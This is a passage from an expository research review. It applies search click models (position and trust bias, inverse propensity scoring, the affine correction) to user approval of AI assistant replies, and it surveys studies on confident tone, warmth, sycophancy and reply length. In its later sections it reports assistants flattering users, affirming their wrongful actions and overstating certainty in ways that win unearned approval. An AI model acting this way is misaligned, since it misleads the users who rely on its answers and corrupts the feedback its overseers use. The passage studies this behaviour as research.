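so the prediction cancels out and leaves plain IPS. The prediction does help with clipping, where the divisor is the minimum propensity. In the example above, a prediction of 0.4 gives an average estimate of $0.4+(0.005-0.004)/0.1=0.41$, with the same variance as clipped IPS. That is much closer to the true 0.5 than 0.05 was. But a prediction of 0.9 gives 0.86, so in positions that few people look at, the estimate is hardly better than the prediction.

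### Why reweighting cannot remove trust bias

Position bias costs relevant documents clicks they would otherwise have had, and a larger weight can make up for them. Trust bias adds mistaken clicks on irrelevant documents. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no IPS estimator can correct for this, whatever weights it uses, except in a special case that they consider too unlikely to matter. They write the trust-bias model as

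$$P(\text{click}) = \alpha_k\gamma+\beta_k,\qquad \alpha_k=\theta_k(\epsilon_k^{+}-\epsilon_k^{-}),\qquad \beta_k=\theta_k\epsilon_k^{-}.$$

As before, $\epsilon_k^{+}$ is the chance that a user who looks at a relevant result clicks it, and $\epsilon_k^{-}$ is the same chance for an irrelevant result, so $\beta_k$ is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result.

The proof uses one query and two documents that always appear in the same order. An IPS estimator divides the first document's click rate by some number $\rho_1$ and the second's by $\rho_2$, and prefers whichever comes out higher. If both documents have the same relevance $x$, the results should tie, which requires

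$$\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}=\frac{\alpha_1x+\beta_1}{\alpha_2x+\beta_2}.$$

Engineers have to choose $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ without knowing $x$, so the right-hand side must be the same for every $x$ between 0 and 1. At $x=0$ it equals $\theta_1\epsilon_1^{-}/\theta_2\epsilon_2^{-}$, and at $x=1$ it equals $\theta_1\epsilon_1^{+}/\theta_2\epsilon_2^{+}$. These match only if $\epsilon_1^{+}/\epsilon_2^{+}=\epsilon_1^{-}/\epsilon_2^{-}$, meaning that a higher position raises clicks on relevant and irrelevant results by the same proportion. The estimates from Gmail and Google Drive don't meet this condition, since $\epsilon_k^{-}$ decreased at lower positions while $\epsilon_k^{+}$ hardly changed.

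For example, suppose every user looks at both results and clicks relevant ones 98% of the time in either position, but clicks irrelevant ones 40% of the time in first place and 5% in second. If clicks in both positions count equally, an irrelevant document looks eight times as good in first place as in second. Dividing first-place clicks by eight corrects this, but makes a relevant document look only an eighth as good in first place as in second.

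Agarwal and colleagues had tried a partial correction, multiplying each IPS-weighted click by $\epsilon_k^{+}/(\epsilon_k^{+}+\epsilon_k^{-})$ so that clicks in highly trusted positions count for less. In the example, this only reduces the eightfold advantage to about sixfold. Rankers trained this way still beat those trained with plain IPS in live tests at Google, so a correction can be useful even if it doesn't remove all the bias.

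### The affine correction

Vardasbi and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the mistaken clicks before rescaling. Their affine estimator replaces each $c$ with

$$\frac{c-\beta_k}{\alpha_k},$$

whose average is $(\alpha_k\gamma+\beta_k-\beta_k)/\alpha_k=\gamma$. In the example, $\alpha_1$ is 0.58 and $\beta_1$ is 0.40, so a click in first place counts as 1.03 and a showing without a click counts as −0.69. An irrelevant document there gets a click 40% of the time, and its gains and losses cancel. In second place, a showing without a click costs only 0.05. A document that users ignore at the top therefore loses much more than one that they ignore further down.

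The researchers tested the estimator on simulated clicks, using documents and relevance labels from Yahoo and Microsoft. With more than a million clicks, it outperformed IPS and Agarwal and colleagues' method, and when position bias was mild, it came close to a ranker trained on the true relevance labels. With fewer clicks, it matched the other methods or did slightly worse. The test favoured the estimator because the simulated users followed the same click model that it assumes.

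The correction requires an estimate of $\beta_k$, and swapping results doesn't provide one. Shuffling a page gives one average click rate per position, $\alpha_k\bar\gamma+\beta_k$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average relevance, and many combinations of $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ produce the same rate. Swapping many individual documents between two positions shows how to convert a click rate in one position into the equivalent rate in the other. If the model is right, that is enough to rank the documents, but not to determine how many clicks a completely irrelevant document would get.

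Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated the trust parameters by expectation-maximisation, and Vardasbi and colleagues later used a simpler version. Collecting more clicks doesn't correct for mistakes in these estimates. In the example, if engineers set $\beta_1$ to 0.30 instead of 0.40, irrelevant documents in first place get an estimated relevance of 0.17.

*Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov, 2021) measured how much such mistakes matter, using 8 million simulated clicks. The table shows the results for a ranker built from decision trees, with graded relevance and the usual amount of position bias. The scores are DCG divided by the best possible DCG, so the maximum is 1.

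| What the ranker learned from | Yahoo data | Microsoft data |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected clicks | 0.691 | 0.402 |
| Affine correction, estimated parameters | 0.763 | 0.477 |
| Affine correction, true parameters | 0.771 | 0.486 |
| True relevance | 0.774 | 0.491 |

Using estimated parameters instead of the true ones lowered the score by less than 0.01, while the correction raised it by more than 0.07. The correction did much worse in some other conditions. With severe position bias and yes-or-no relevance, the same type of ranker scored 0.337 on the Microsoft data with the correction and 0.396 without it. Using the true parameters didn't help, so the problem was variance, not misestimation. The researchers also simulated users who followed a different click model from the one the correction assumed. In 2 of those 16 comparisons, the affine correction did worse than no correction, in one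 case scoring 0.364 compared with 0.407.

The paper's own mixture method takes the click rates of many documents in the same position, fits one distribution for relevant documents and another for irrelevant ones, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each document is to be relevant, without first estimating the bias parameters. It scored 0.420 where the affine correction scored 0.337, and it always beat uncorrected clicks when the click model was wrong. With neural-network rankers and graded relevance, however, the affine correction was slightly better. The mixture method also needs enough repeats of each query to distinguish the two groups, about 15 in these simulations.

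### The limits of correcting individual clicks

Oosterhuis examined which kinds of user behaviour this whole approach could correct for. Nearly all the existing estimators turn each showing into a number and then average the numbers. Suppose that a showing counts as $f_1$ with a click and $f_0$ without one. If the probability of a click is $P$, the average is

$$Pf_1+(1-P)f_0=f_0+P(f_1-f_0).$$

This value changes linearly with $P$. For a document that always appears in the same setting, the value can equal relevance only if $P$ also changes linearly with relevance, as it does in the position-based and trust-bias models.

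Some plausible user behaviour doesn't fit these corrections. For example, users might look at the whole page and choose one result, with a probability equal to its relevance divided by the total relevance of everything on the page. If the other results add up to 0.5, raising a document's relevance from 0.1 to 0.2 lifts its click rate from 17% to 29%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the rate only from 62% to 64%. No fixed credit per click is right for both changes. Oosterhuis recommends that researchers call the field "debiased" or "click-based" instead of "unbiased".

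Fitting a complete click model avoids this restriction, but more than one set of values may explain the clicks equally well. Oosterhuis gives an example with four documents and two rankings:

| Ranking | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, 90% | B, 64% | C, 40% | D, 5% |
| Second | B, 80% | A, 72% | D, 20% | C, 10% |

If everyone looks at the first position, the position-based model gives A a relevance of 0.9 and B a relevance of 0.8. It also shows that C is twice as relevant as D. But C's relevance is 0.4 if everyone looks at the third position and 1 if only 40% do. C could therefore be the best document on the page or worse than both A and B. More clicks on these two rankings wouldn't show which is true, but clicks on a ranking that put C or D in one of the top two positions would.

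*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) describes separating relevance from user bias as the central problem of the field. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when two-tower models, a popular type, can separate them. These models use one neural network to score relevance and another to score the effects of presentation, then add the scores to predict clicks. If the model has a separate relevance score for each document, the same documents must appear in different positions, and these swaps must connect all the positions, directly or through a chain. If the model predicts relevance from the documents' features, it is enough for similar documents to appear in different positions.

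In their simulations, two-tower models recovered the position bias even from a ranker that never changed its order, as long as the model matched the users' behaviour. The researchers then gave the ranker 136 features and the two-tower model only 100 of them, which made the position-bias estimates inaccurate. The error grew as the rankings became less random. A ranker can use the hidden features to put good documents at the top, and the model may then attribute the effect of their quality to position. Weighting the data by how often each document appeared in each position removed the extra error from less random rankings, but not the error from the missing features. It didn't help when the ranker never varied its order.

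Presentation effects beyond position make the separation harder. Five positions, three types of content and two types of device give 30 combinations for the data to connect.

### Tests on Baidu's search logs

Most of these results come from simulations in which the researchers chose how users behave. The largest public test on real clicks uses a dataset from Baidu, with more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the experiments released with it, none of four corrections clearly beat training on uncorrected clicks. Hager and colleagues found problems with those experiments. For example, the IPS runs used position-bias values built into a software library instead of estimates from Baidu's logs.

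They repeated the comparison with cleaner data, better features and careful tuning, training on about 1.8 million sessions. They scored each ranker by its DCG over the top ten results, using the experts' ratings. A random order scored 6.69. With features from their own language model, the results were:

| Training method | Uncorrected | IPS | Best other correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict each click separately | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 |
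| Compare all results on a page | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 |
| Compare pairs of results | 8.23 | Not tested | 8.22 |

Changing the training method raised the uncorrected score by almost 0.7, while the largest gain from any correction was 0.11 and was not statistically significant. IPS made the first method significantly worse. When the researchers trained language models from scratch on the clicks, IPS reduced the score from 7.25 to 6.30 with the first method and from 8.48 to 7.45 with the second. A two-tower model raised the score with the first method from 7.25 to 7.46, but the best language model overall used no correction.

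The logs showed a strong position bias, so a lack of bias can't explain these results. Correcting for it improved predictions of clicks but didn't lead to rankings that the experts preferred. BM25, a keyword-matching formula that learns nothing from clicks, scored 9.54, well above every ranker trained on them. One possible reason is that the clicks came only from the top ten results, while the experts also rated documents from much further down. Another is that experts and users may disagree about relevance, since a user may have a personal context or an earlier search in mind that the expert can't see.

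Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found another problem in the Baidu data. Users often stop once they have what they need, so a relevant document may get no click even if the user looked at it. About two-thirds of the sessions with clicks had exactly one click, and only 1.2% had more than two, although many pages contained several relevant results. The researchers added a second propensity, the chance that a page attracts any click, and used it to give less weight to sessions likely to contain many relevant but unclicked results.

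They trained on about 485,000 sessions and scored the rankers on a scale with a maximum of 1. The ranker trained on uncorrected clicks scored 0.4948. Correcting for position alone made almost no difference, as in Hager and colleagues' tests, with IPS scoring 0.4925 and the dual learning algorithm 0.4952. The new method scored 0.5020, a statistically significant improvement of about 1.5% over uncorrected clicks. Neither study tested the affine correction.

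Both studies also used the same position propensities for every user. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, 2025) adapts IPS to differences in how people browse, and reports that this was effective on two partly simulated datasets and one real one.

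## What carries over from a page of results to a single reply?

An assistant usually gives one reply instead of a ranked list of results. Parts of the click models still apply, because a user has to read and judge a reply before approving of it, much as a searcher has to look at a result before clicking. The table pairs each part of the models with its nearest counterpart and shows which pairings are based on measurements.

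| On a results page | With an assistant | Evidence for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Order of two replies side by side | Measured for AI judges, assumed for people |
| Position | Place of a reply in the conversation | Measured |
| Position | Place of a claim within a reply | Measured for reading, assumed for approval |
| Examination | Reading the passage and being disposed to react | Measured, but in separate studies |
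| Trust bias | Accepting a wrong claim because the assistant sounds sure | Measured for a warm tone, using agreement instead of approval |
| Cascade | Stopping at the first answer that seems sufficient | Measured on search pages with AI summaries, without randomisation |
| Attractiveness and satisfaction | Pleasure on reading and usefulness later | Mostly an argument |

### Order and place

If the first of two replies shown side by side has an advantage $b$, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

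$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid y_1 \text{ first}) = \sigma(r_1-r_2+b).$$

Researchers have measured this effect in language models that judge replies in place of people. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), moving the reply that humans preferred from first place to second raised the AI judge's agreement with them from 63.03% to 69.30%, so $b$ was negative for that judge. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the bias is strongest when the two replies are close in quality. This follows from the formula, since $b$ matters most when $r_1-r_2$ is near zero.

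People may have a similar bias, but the remedy is the same as in search. If a company shows each pair equally often in both orders, the reply with the higher score wins more than half the time overall, whatever the value of $b$. This works because swapping the two replies leaves their text unchanged.

A reply's place in the conversation is harder to randomise. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up cluster around goodbyes, which shows that position matters, but a company can't test this by moving a goodbye to the start of a conversation.

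### How much of a reply people read

A claim's position in a reply probably affects whether anyone reads it. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* describes a study of the AI-written summaries Google puts above its search results. The median user scrolled 30% of the way into the summary. Scrolling is a rough measure of reading, but a claim near the end of a long summary can't affect someone who never scrolled that far.

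Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, tracked the eyes of 36 people as they completed ten search tasks on imitation Google pages with an AI summary above the usual links. The top left of the page still drew the most attention, as in older studies, and people engaged significantly more with the AI text than with the links. But the AI text was always at the top, so the experiment can't separate its appeal from the effect of its position.

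Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of assistant replies and chose between them. The replies averaged only 58 words, yet the readers' eyes never stopped on about half of the words. This shows that people read selectively even when the reply is short and their task is to judge it. It doesn't mean that they missed half the content, because skilled readers can skip many short and predictable words without missing the meaning.

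A long look at a reply could reflect either interest or difficulty, so reading time is not a simple sign of approval. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that readers spent slightly less time per word on the replies that earlier annotators had preferred. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 38 students read pairs of chatbot answers, the preferred texts tended to get more time per unit of screen area and more backward glances. The two studies used different measures and texts.

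Copying is an even weaker sign that someone has read a passage. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people to write an announcement or a flatshare advertisement with the help of GPT-5.4, which took about 22 minutes on average. Right after submitting their drafts, the participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions about facts in them, such as times, places and house rules. They got 881 of 1,187 questions right, or 74%. If they guessed at random when they didn't know, they knew about 66% of the answers and had included the other third of the facts in their drafts without taking them in.

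Mei and colleagues also tried to predict which facts people would recognise from their mouse movements, scrolling, copying and editing. Given one fact that someone had recognised and one that someone had not, their system ranked the recognised fact higher about 81% of the time. Sustained activity, such as returning to a passage, revising it or checking the draft against the chat, was especially informative. A company could in principle use such records to estimate whether a user had read a particular claim, whereas click models can only infer this from position. It would still need to know whether the user was inclined to react.

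### Checking and trust

An assistant's reply has no ranking for users to trust, but users may still accept a claim because of how it sounds, and they can only correct this by checking the claim.

Users seldom check an answer by following the assistant's sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every assistant. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants whose references were poor. Twelve students are too few to compare the assistants reliably, but the low rate of checking is striking because the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

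Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran a larger, randomised experiment. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, three of which were right and three wrong. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Each page had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded the pages participants opened. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy.

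Most people either always checked or never did. Of the participants, 82 opened at least one web page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. People who reported more trust in chatbots checked less, although the researchers measured trust after the task, when the answers could already have affected it. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked, so the wrong answers evidently didn't look suspicious enough to prompt more checking.

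Searching the web didn't reliably help either. People who opened more ordinary web pages were not significantly more accurate. People who opened more AI pages were more accurate overall, but not significantly so when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers chose questions with confusing online sources, so checking may work better on easier questions.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But when the chatbot was right, the warm style raised the odds almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may make people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm group was not significantly less accurate than the neutral group.

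This is the closest of these measurements to trust bias in an assistant, though it doesn't fully match the definition. The experiment varied the chatbot's warmth instead of how sure it sounded, and it recorded which answer people chose instead of whether they would have pressed thumbs-up.

### Stopping at an answer that seems sufficient

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* provides the largest set of observations on whether the cascade model applies to AI answers. It analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

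| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% of visits | Does not apply |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

These figures fit the idea that people stop when the summary seems to answer their question, but Google doesn't add summaries at random. They appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two. Summaries often appeared for questions, and someone who asks a question may be more likely to stop after a short answer of any kind. Pew also repeated the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so it will have misclassified some pages. And a session can end because the user is satisfied or has given up.

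In the study that Search Engine Land described, 19% of mobile searchers and 7.4% of desktop searchers clicked a citation, a higher rate than Pew found. One likely reason is that Pew counted visits, while the other study counted people, who may click only once in several searches.

If the cascade model also holds within a reply, a plausible but wrong opening sentence could stop someone from reading the correction or warning below it, though none of these studies tested that. The model would also make the last message in a conversation ambiguous, because the user leaves the same way whether the answer was sufficient or only seemed so.

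### Pleasure now and usefulness later

Chapelle and Zhang's model separates a result's attractiveness, which leads to the click, from the user's satisfaction with the page behind it. An assistant's reply has no page behind it, and users have usually read at least some of it before they react. But they discover some of its value later, when they run the code or act on the advice, so an immediate thumbs-up records how the reply seemed at the time.

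In a conversation, the nearest equivalent to going back and clicking another result is sending a follow-up message. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024), Kim, Choi and colleagues examined 2,061 exchanges from Cue:, a conversational search engine run by the Korean company Naver. They used GPT-4 to sort the follow-ups into types, with about 73% accuracy, and compared the types with ratings of the replies.

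Replies scored lower when the user went on to rephrase the request, rule something out or criticise the answer. Requests for more information were a better sign, suggesting that the user was broadly satisfied.

Eight trained evaluators provided the ratings and also judged whether each reply was factually correct. Replies that users criticised tended to score poorly on correctness, so users notice some errors. But someone who believes a wrong reply has no reason to complain, and follow-ups can't reveal a problem that appears only after the conversation ends.

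### A formula for approval

The trust-bias model from search can be adapted by replacing position with style:

$$P(\text{approval}) = \theta(s)\left[\epsilon^{+}(s)\,c+\epsilon^{-}(s)\,(1-c)\right].$$

- $P(\text{approval})$ is the probability that the company logs one chosen signal of approval, such as a thumbs-up. Hearts or copying would need their own values for the other terms.
- $s$ is the reply's style, meaning its surface features taken together.
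- $c$ is the probability that the reply is correct. It takes the place of relevance, $\gamma$.
- $\theta(s)$ is the propensity, the probability that the user reads the relevant passage and is disposed to react to it.
- $\epsilon^{+}(s)$ is the probability that such a user approves if the reply is correct.
- $\epsilon^{-}(s)$ is the probability that such a user approves if the reply is wrong.

The propensity combines two steps, reading the response and then reacting to it. In search, almost anyone who looks at a result and likes it will click, because clicking is how they get to the page. Pressing thumbs-up gets the user nothing, and few people do it. Unwillingness to react is therefore probably a much greater obstacle to feedback than failure to read. Willingness to react may also depend on style, since a friendly goodbye invites a friendly response.

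Style can therefore increase approval in two ways that have different consequences. A higher $\theta(s)$ produces more reactions to correct and wrong replies in the same proportion. A higher $\epsilon^{-}(s)$ produces more approval of wrong replies only. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{approval})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approval})}=\frac{\epsilon^{+}(s)}{\epsilon^{-}(s)}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

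The propensity cancels out, so how much we can learn about correctness from an approval depends on the ratio of $\epsilon^{+}$ to $\epsilon^{-}$, and we learn nothing if they are equal.

Suppose users accept 60% of a chatbot's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones when its style is neutral, a ratio of 2. If a warm style doubles the odds of acceptance for both, users accept 75% and 46%, and the ratio falls to 1.6. A style that raises the odds of acceptance by the same factor for right and wrong answers therefore makes approval weaker evidence that an answer is right.

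The formula treats every reply as either right or wrong, although many are partly both, and it doesn't account for whether a correct reply is useful. It also uses the same values for every user and topic, but Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. It covers only approval, so thumbs-down ratings need a separate formula.

### Where the comparison breaks down

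A search engine can move a document from fifth place to first without changing the document, but a reply's style is part of its text, so changing the style means rewriting the text and may alter the content. Emojis are easy to remove, but "I'm not certain" conveys information as well as tone. If an assistant hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, users are right to trust its confident replies more, and a correction that removed the whole effect of confidence on their feedback would discard useful evidence.

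Styles are also much harder to count than positions. Agarwal and colleagues could fit their model because they assumed that mistaken clicks depended on the position and not the document, which added only two parameters for each of the few positions on a page. Five surface features at three levels each already give 243 styles, and users may respond to the same style differently on different subjects.

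A page of results also has only one first place, so a ranker can't increase clicks by putting every document there. An assistant has no such limit and can make every reply flattering. Training on approval pushes it towards whichever style gets the most approval, and as it stops producing other styles, the logs no longer include the examples needed for comparison.

Click models rely on data showing the same page in several positions, which Chapelle and Zhang say is usual because rankings keep changing. But an assistant writes a new reply for each conversation, and its style tends to vary with the question, so the same content rarely appears in two styles. If cheerful replies get more approval than plain ones, users may like cheerfulness, or the assistant may be cheerful mainly when the question is easy and its answer is right. Yazan and colleagues could tell these explanations apart because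 they had the same answers rewritten in a second style, but ordinary logs don't contain such pairs.

The last difference is that users can judge relevance more easily than correctness. Searchers are usually good judges of relevance because they know what they were looking for and can open the page to see whether it helps. Correctness doesn't depend on what the user wanted, and someone who asks a question often doesn't know the answer. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 12,000 votes between pairs of replies from assistants with web search, does not treat the preferred reply as the correct one. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time when ties were excluded, compared with 50% by chance. But the experts were also giving preferences, so this doesn't show how often users chose the correct reply.

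When users can't tell right replies from wrong ones, $\epsilon^{+}(s)$ and $\epsilon^{-}(s)$ are almost equal. The affine correction subtracts the approval that a wrong reply would get and divides the rest by $\theta(s)\,[\epsilon^{+}(s)-\epsilon^{-}(s)]$, which is then close to zero. Dividing by such a small number turns small errors in the estimates into very large ones. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, the approvals contain no information about correctness, so no correction can recover any.

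## Which surface features win approval without making a reply more correct?

A surface feature wins unearned approval if it makes people rate a reply more highly without making the reply more accurate. To show this, a study must measure approval and accuracy separately, and most studies measure only approval.

Studies also differ in whose approval they measure. Paid raters follow instructions and can take time to check facts, while participants in experiments often judge an imagined situation. Only people using a product for their own purposes produce engagement signals. Nearly all the evidence on confidence and flattery comes from raters and participants, while most of the evidence on length and layout comes from people comparing two replies on a public website or in a chat app.

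### Confident wording

Paid raters miss more errors in replies that sound sure. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The models wrote some replies under a hidden instruction to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific then judged 1,500 replies. One group gave each reply an overall score from 1 to 5, and a second marked specific errors, with instructions to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates.

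The table shows the share of replies in which each group found an error. It leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, raters | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
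| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters found factual errors in cautious replies at more than half the rate researchers did, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative replies.

The instructions also changed what the models wrote. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain their lower true error rate. The researchers checked only about 60 replies per instruction, counting two further instructions about vocabulary, so the 12-point difference between cautious and authoritative replies could be due to chance. But the raters' figures, which fell by more than two-thirds, come from several times as many replies. Even if both kinds of reply had the same number of errors, the raters would have missed more of them in the authoritative ones.

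An earlier round with 900 replies suggests why. The researchers included some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. People's general impression of a reply seems to affect whether they think it contains errors. In the same round, refusals lowered a reply's overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

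Complex vocabulary didn't hide errors in this way. Raters found factual errors in 4.4% of replies written in complex language and 5.1% of those in simple language. The researchers also found errors in fewer of the complex replies, 18.6% compared with 25.0% of the simple ones.

A tone that hides errors raises $\epsilon^{-}(s)$, the term in the approval formula for the chance that a user approves of a wrong reply. The effect on overall scores was less clear. Raters' scores for assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but this may be because good replies sound more assertive. When the instructions varied the tone, authoritative replies scored only slightly higher than usual, while cautious ones scored the lowest.

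Sounding unsure may lose a reply more approval than sounding certain gains it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with ones that added "strengtheners", which express certainty, or "weakeners", which express doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the model would prefer a plain statement to a weakened one more than 99% of the time. In existing preference data, human annotators were also biased against weakeners but showed no preference for strengtheners.

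Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because an unnecessary "I think" makes a correct answer less useful. But we can't tell from an average score whether the reward model penalised hedges less when the answer was doubtful and the hedge was useful. The same research found that models trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than expressions of uncertainty, while the versions without that training used more expressions of uncertainty.

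*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which participants judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each answer came with an explanation, and the explanations varied in wording and length. Participants had the least confidence in answers whose explanation included "I am not sure", more in those with "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that expressed high confidence. This is sensible if the wording reflects how likely the model is to be right.

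Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants reported their confidence and didn't rate the replies, but people are presumably more likely to approve of a wrong answer if they believe it.

### Agreement and flattery

Sun and Wang (2025) treat a model's stance and demeanour as separate variables in their study of how sycophancy affects trust. An assistant can agree curtly or disagree warmly, so a study that changes stance and demeanour together can't show which one people liked.

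In existing human preference data, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people comparing replies were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. When the choice was between a correct reply and a convincingly written sycophantic one, both people and reward models preferred the sycophantic reply "a non-negligible fraction of the time". This suggests that they usually preferred the correct one. If so, such comparisons still contain information about correctness, though agreement distorts it.

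*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticised research on sycophancy for measuring what models do without evaluating how people perceive it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on requests for advice and on descriptions of harmful behaviour. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had decided against the poster every time, but the models still affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

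The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points. That wording comes from the abstract, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely". On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the chart shows the models 48 points higher, at about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate was 0%, so the models' 51% can only be a difference in points. The average of 48 and 51 is 49.5. On the general questions, the models therefore affirmed users more than twice as often as people did, a much larger gap than the usual wording implies.

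Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed their answers, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

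| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

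In the live chat, perceived quality rose by 0.46 points, a statistically clear but modest increase. Participants reported whether they intended to come back, but the researchers didn't observe whether anyone did.

The first two experiments are better evidence of unearned approval, because the sycophantic reply contradicted the forum's verdict on who was right. The live chat had no independent verdict, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. None of the experiments had a neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come partly from disliking criticism rather than entirely from enjoying agreement.

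In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, tone mattered much less than agreement. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on perceived quality or on participants' intention to return. But Yazan and colleagues found that warmth made people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. They asked factual questions, while Cheng and colleagues asked about personal conflicts, where people may care more about the verdict than the chatbot's tone.

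The second experiment showed presentation bias especially clearly. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher and their own likelihood of returning 0.67 points higher than participants who were told the reply came from AI.

People may also fail to recognise agreement as a bias. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If users think an agreeable reply is fair, asking them to rate fairness instead of enjoyment won't remove the bias.

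Ratings from product users support the same conclusion, but less precisely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations with an assistant, and classified the conversations by their potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's view of reality. Ratings were more often thumbs-up in conversations where this potential was moderate or severe than in conversations overall. This held for every type of disempowerment the paper examined.

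That share compares positive ratings with negative ones, so a style that made users equally more likely to press either button wouldn't raise it. But it doesn't show which features users liked. People who discuss personal problems may also rate replies more generously, whatever the assistant writes.

### Length and Arena's style control

The largest body of evidence on length comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. The visitors are loosely product users because they ask their own questions, but the site is designed for comparing models. Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model one score instead of scoring each reply.

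LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds differences in style to the formula. LMSYS was the group running the site at the time. If model A meets model B,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(r_A-r_B+\sum_j w_j z_j\Big).$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_j$ is the difference between the two replies on style feature $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. For length, the difference is

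$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B},$$

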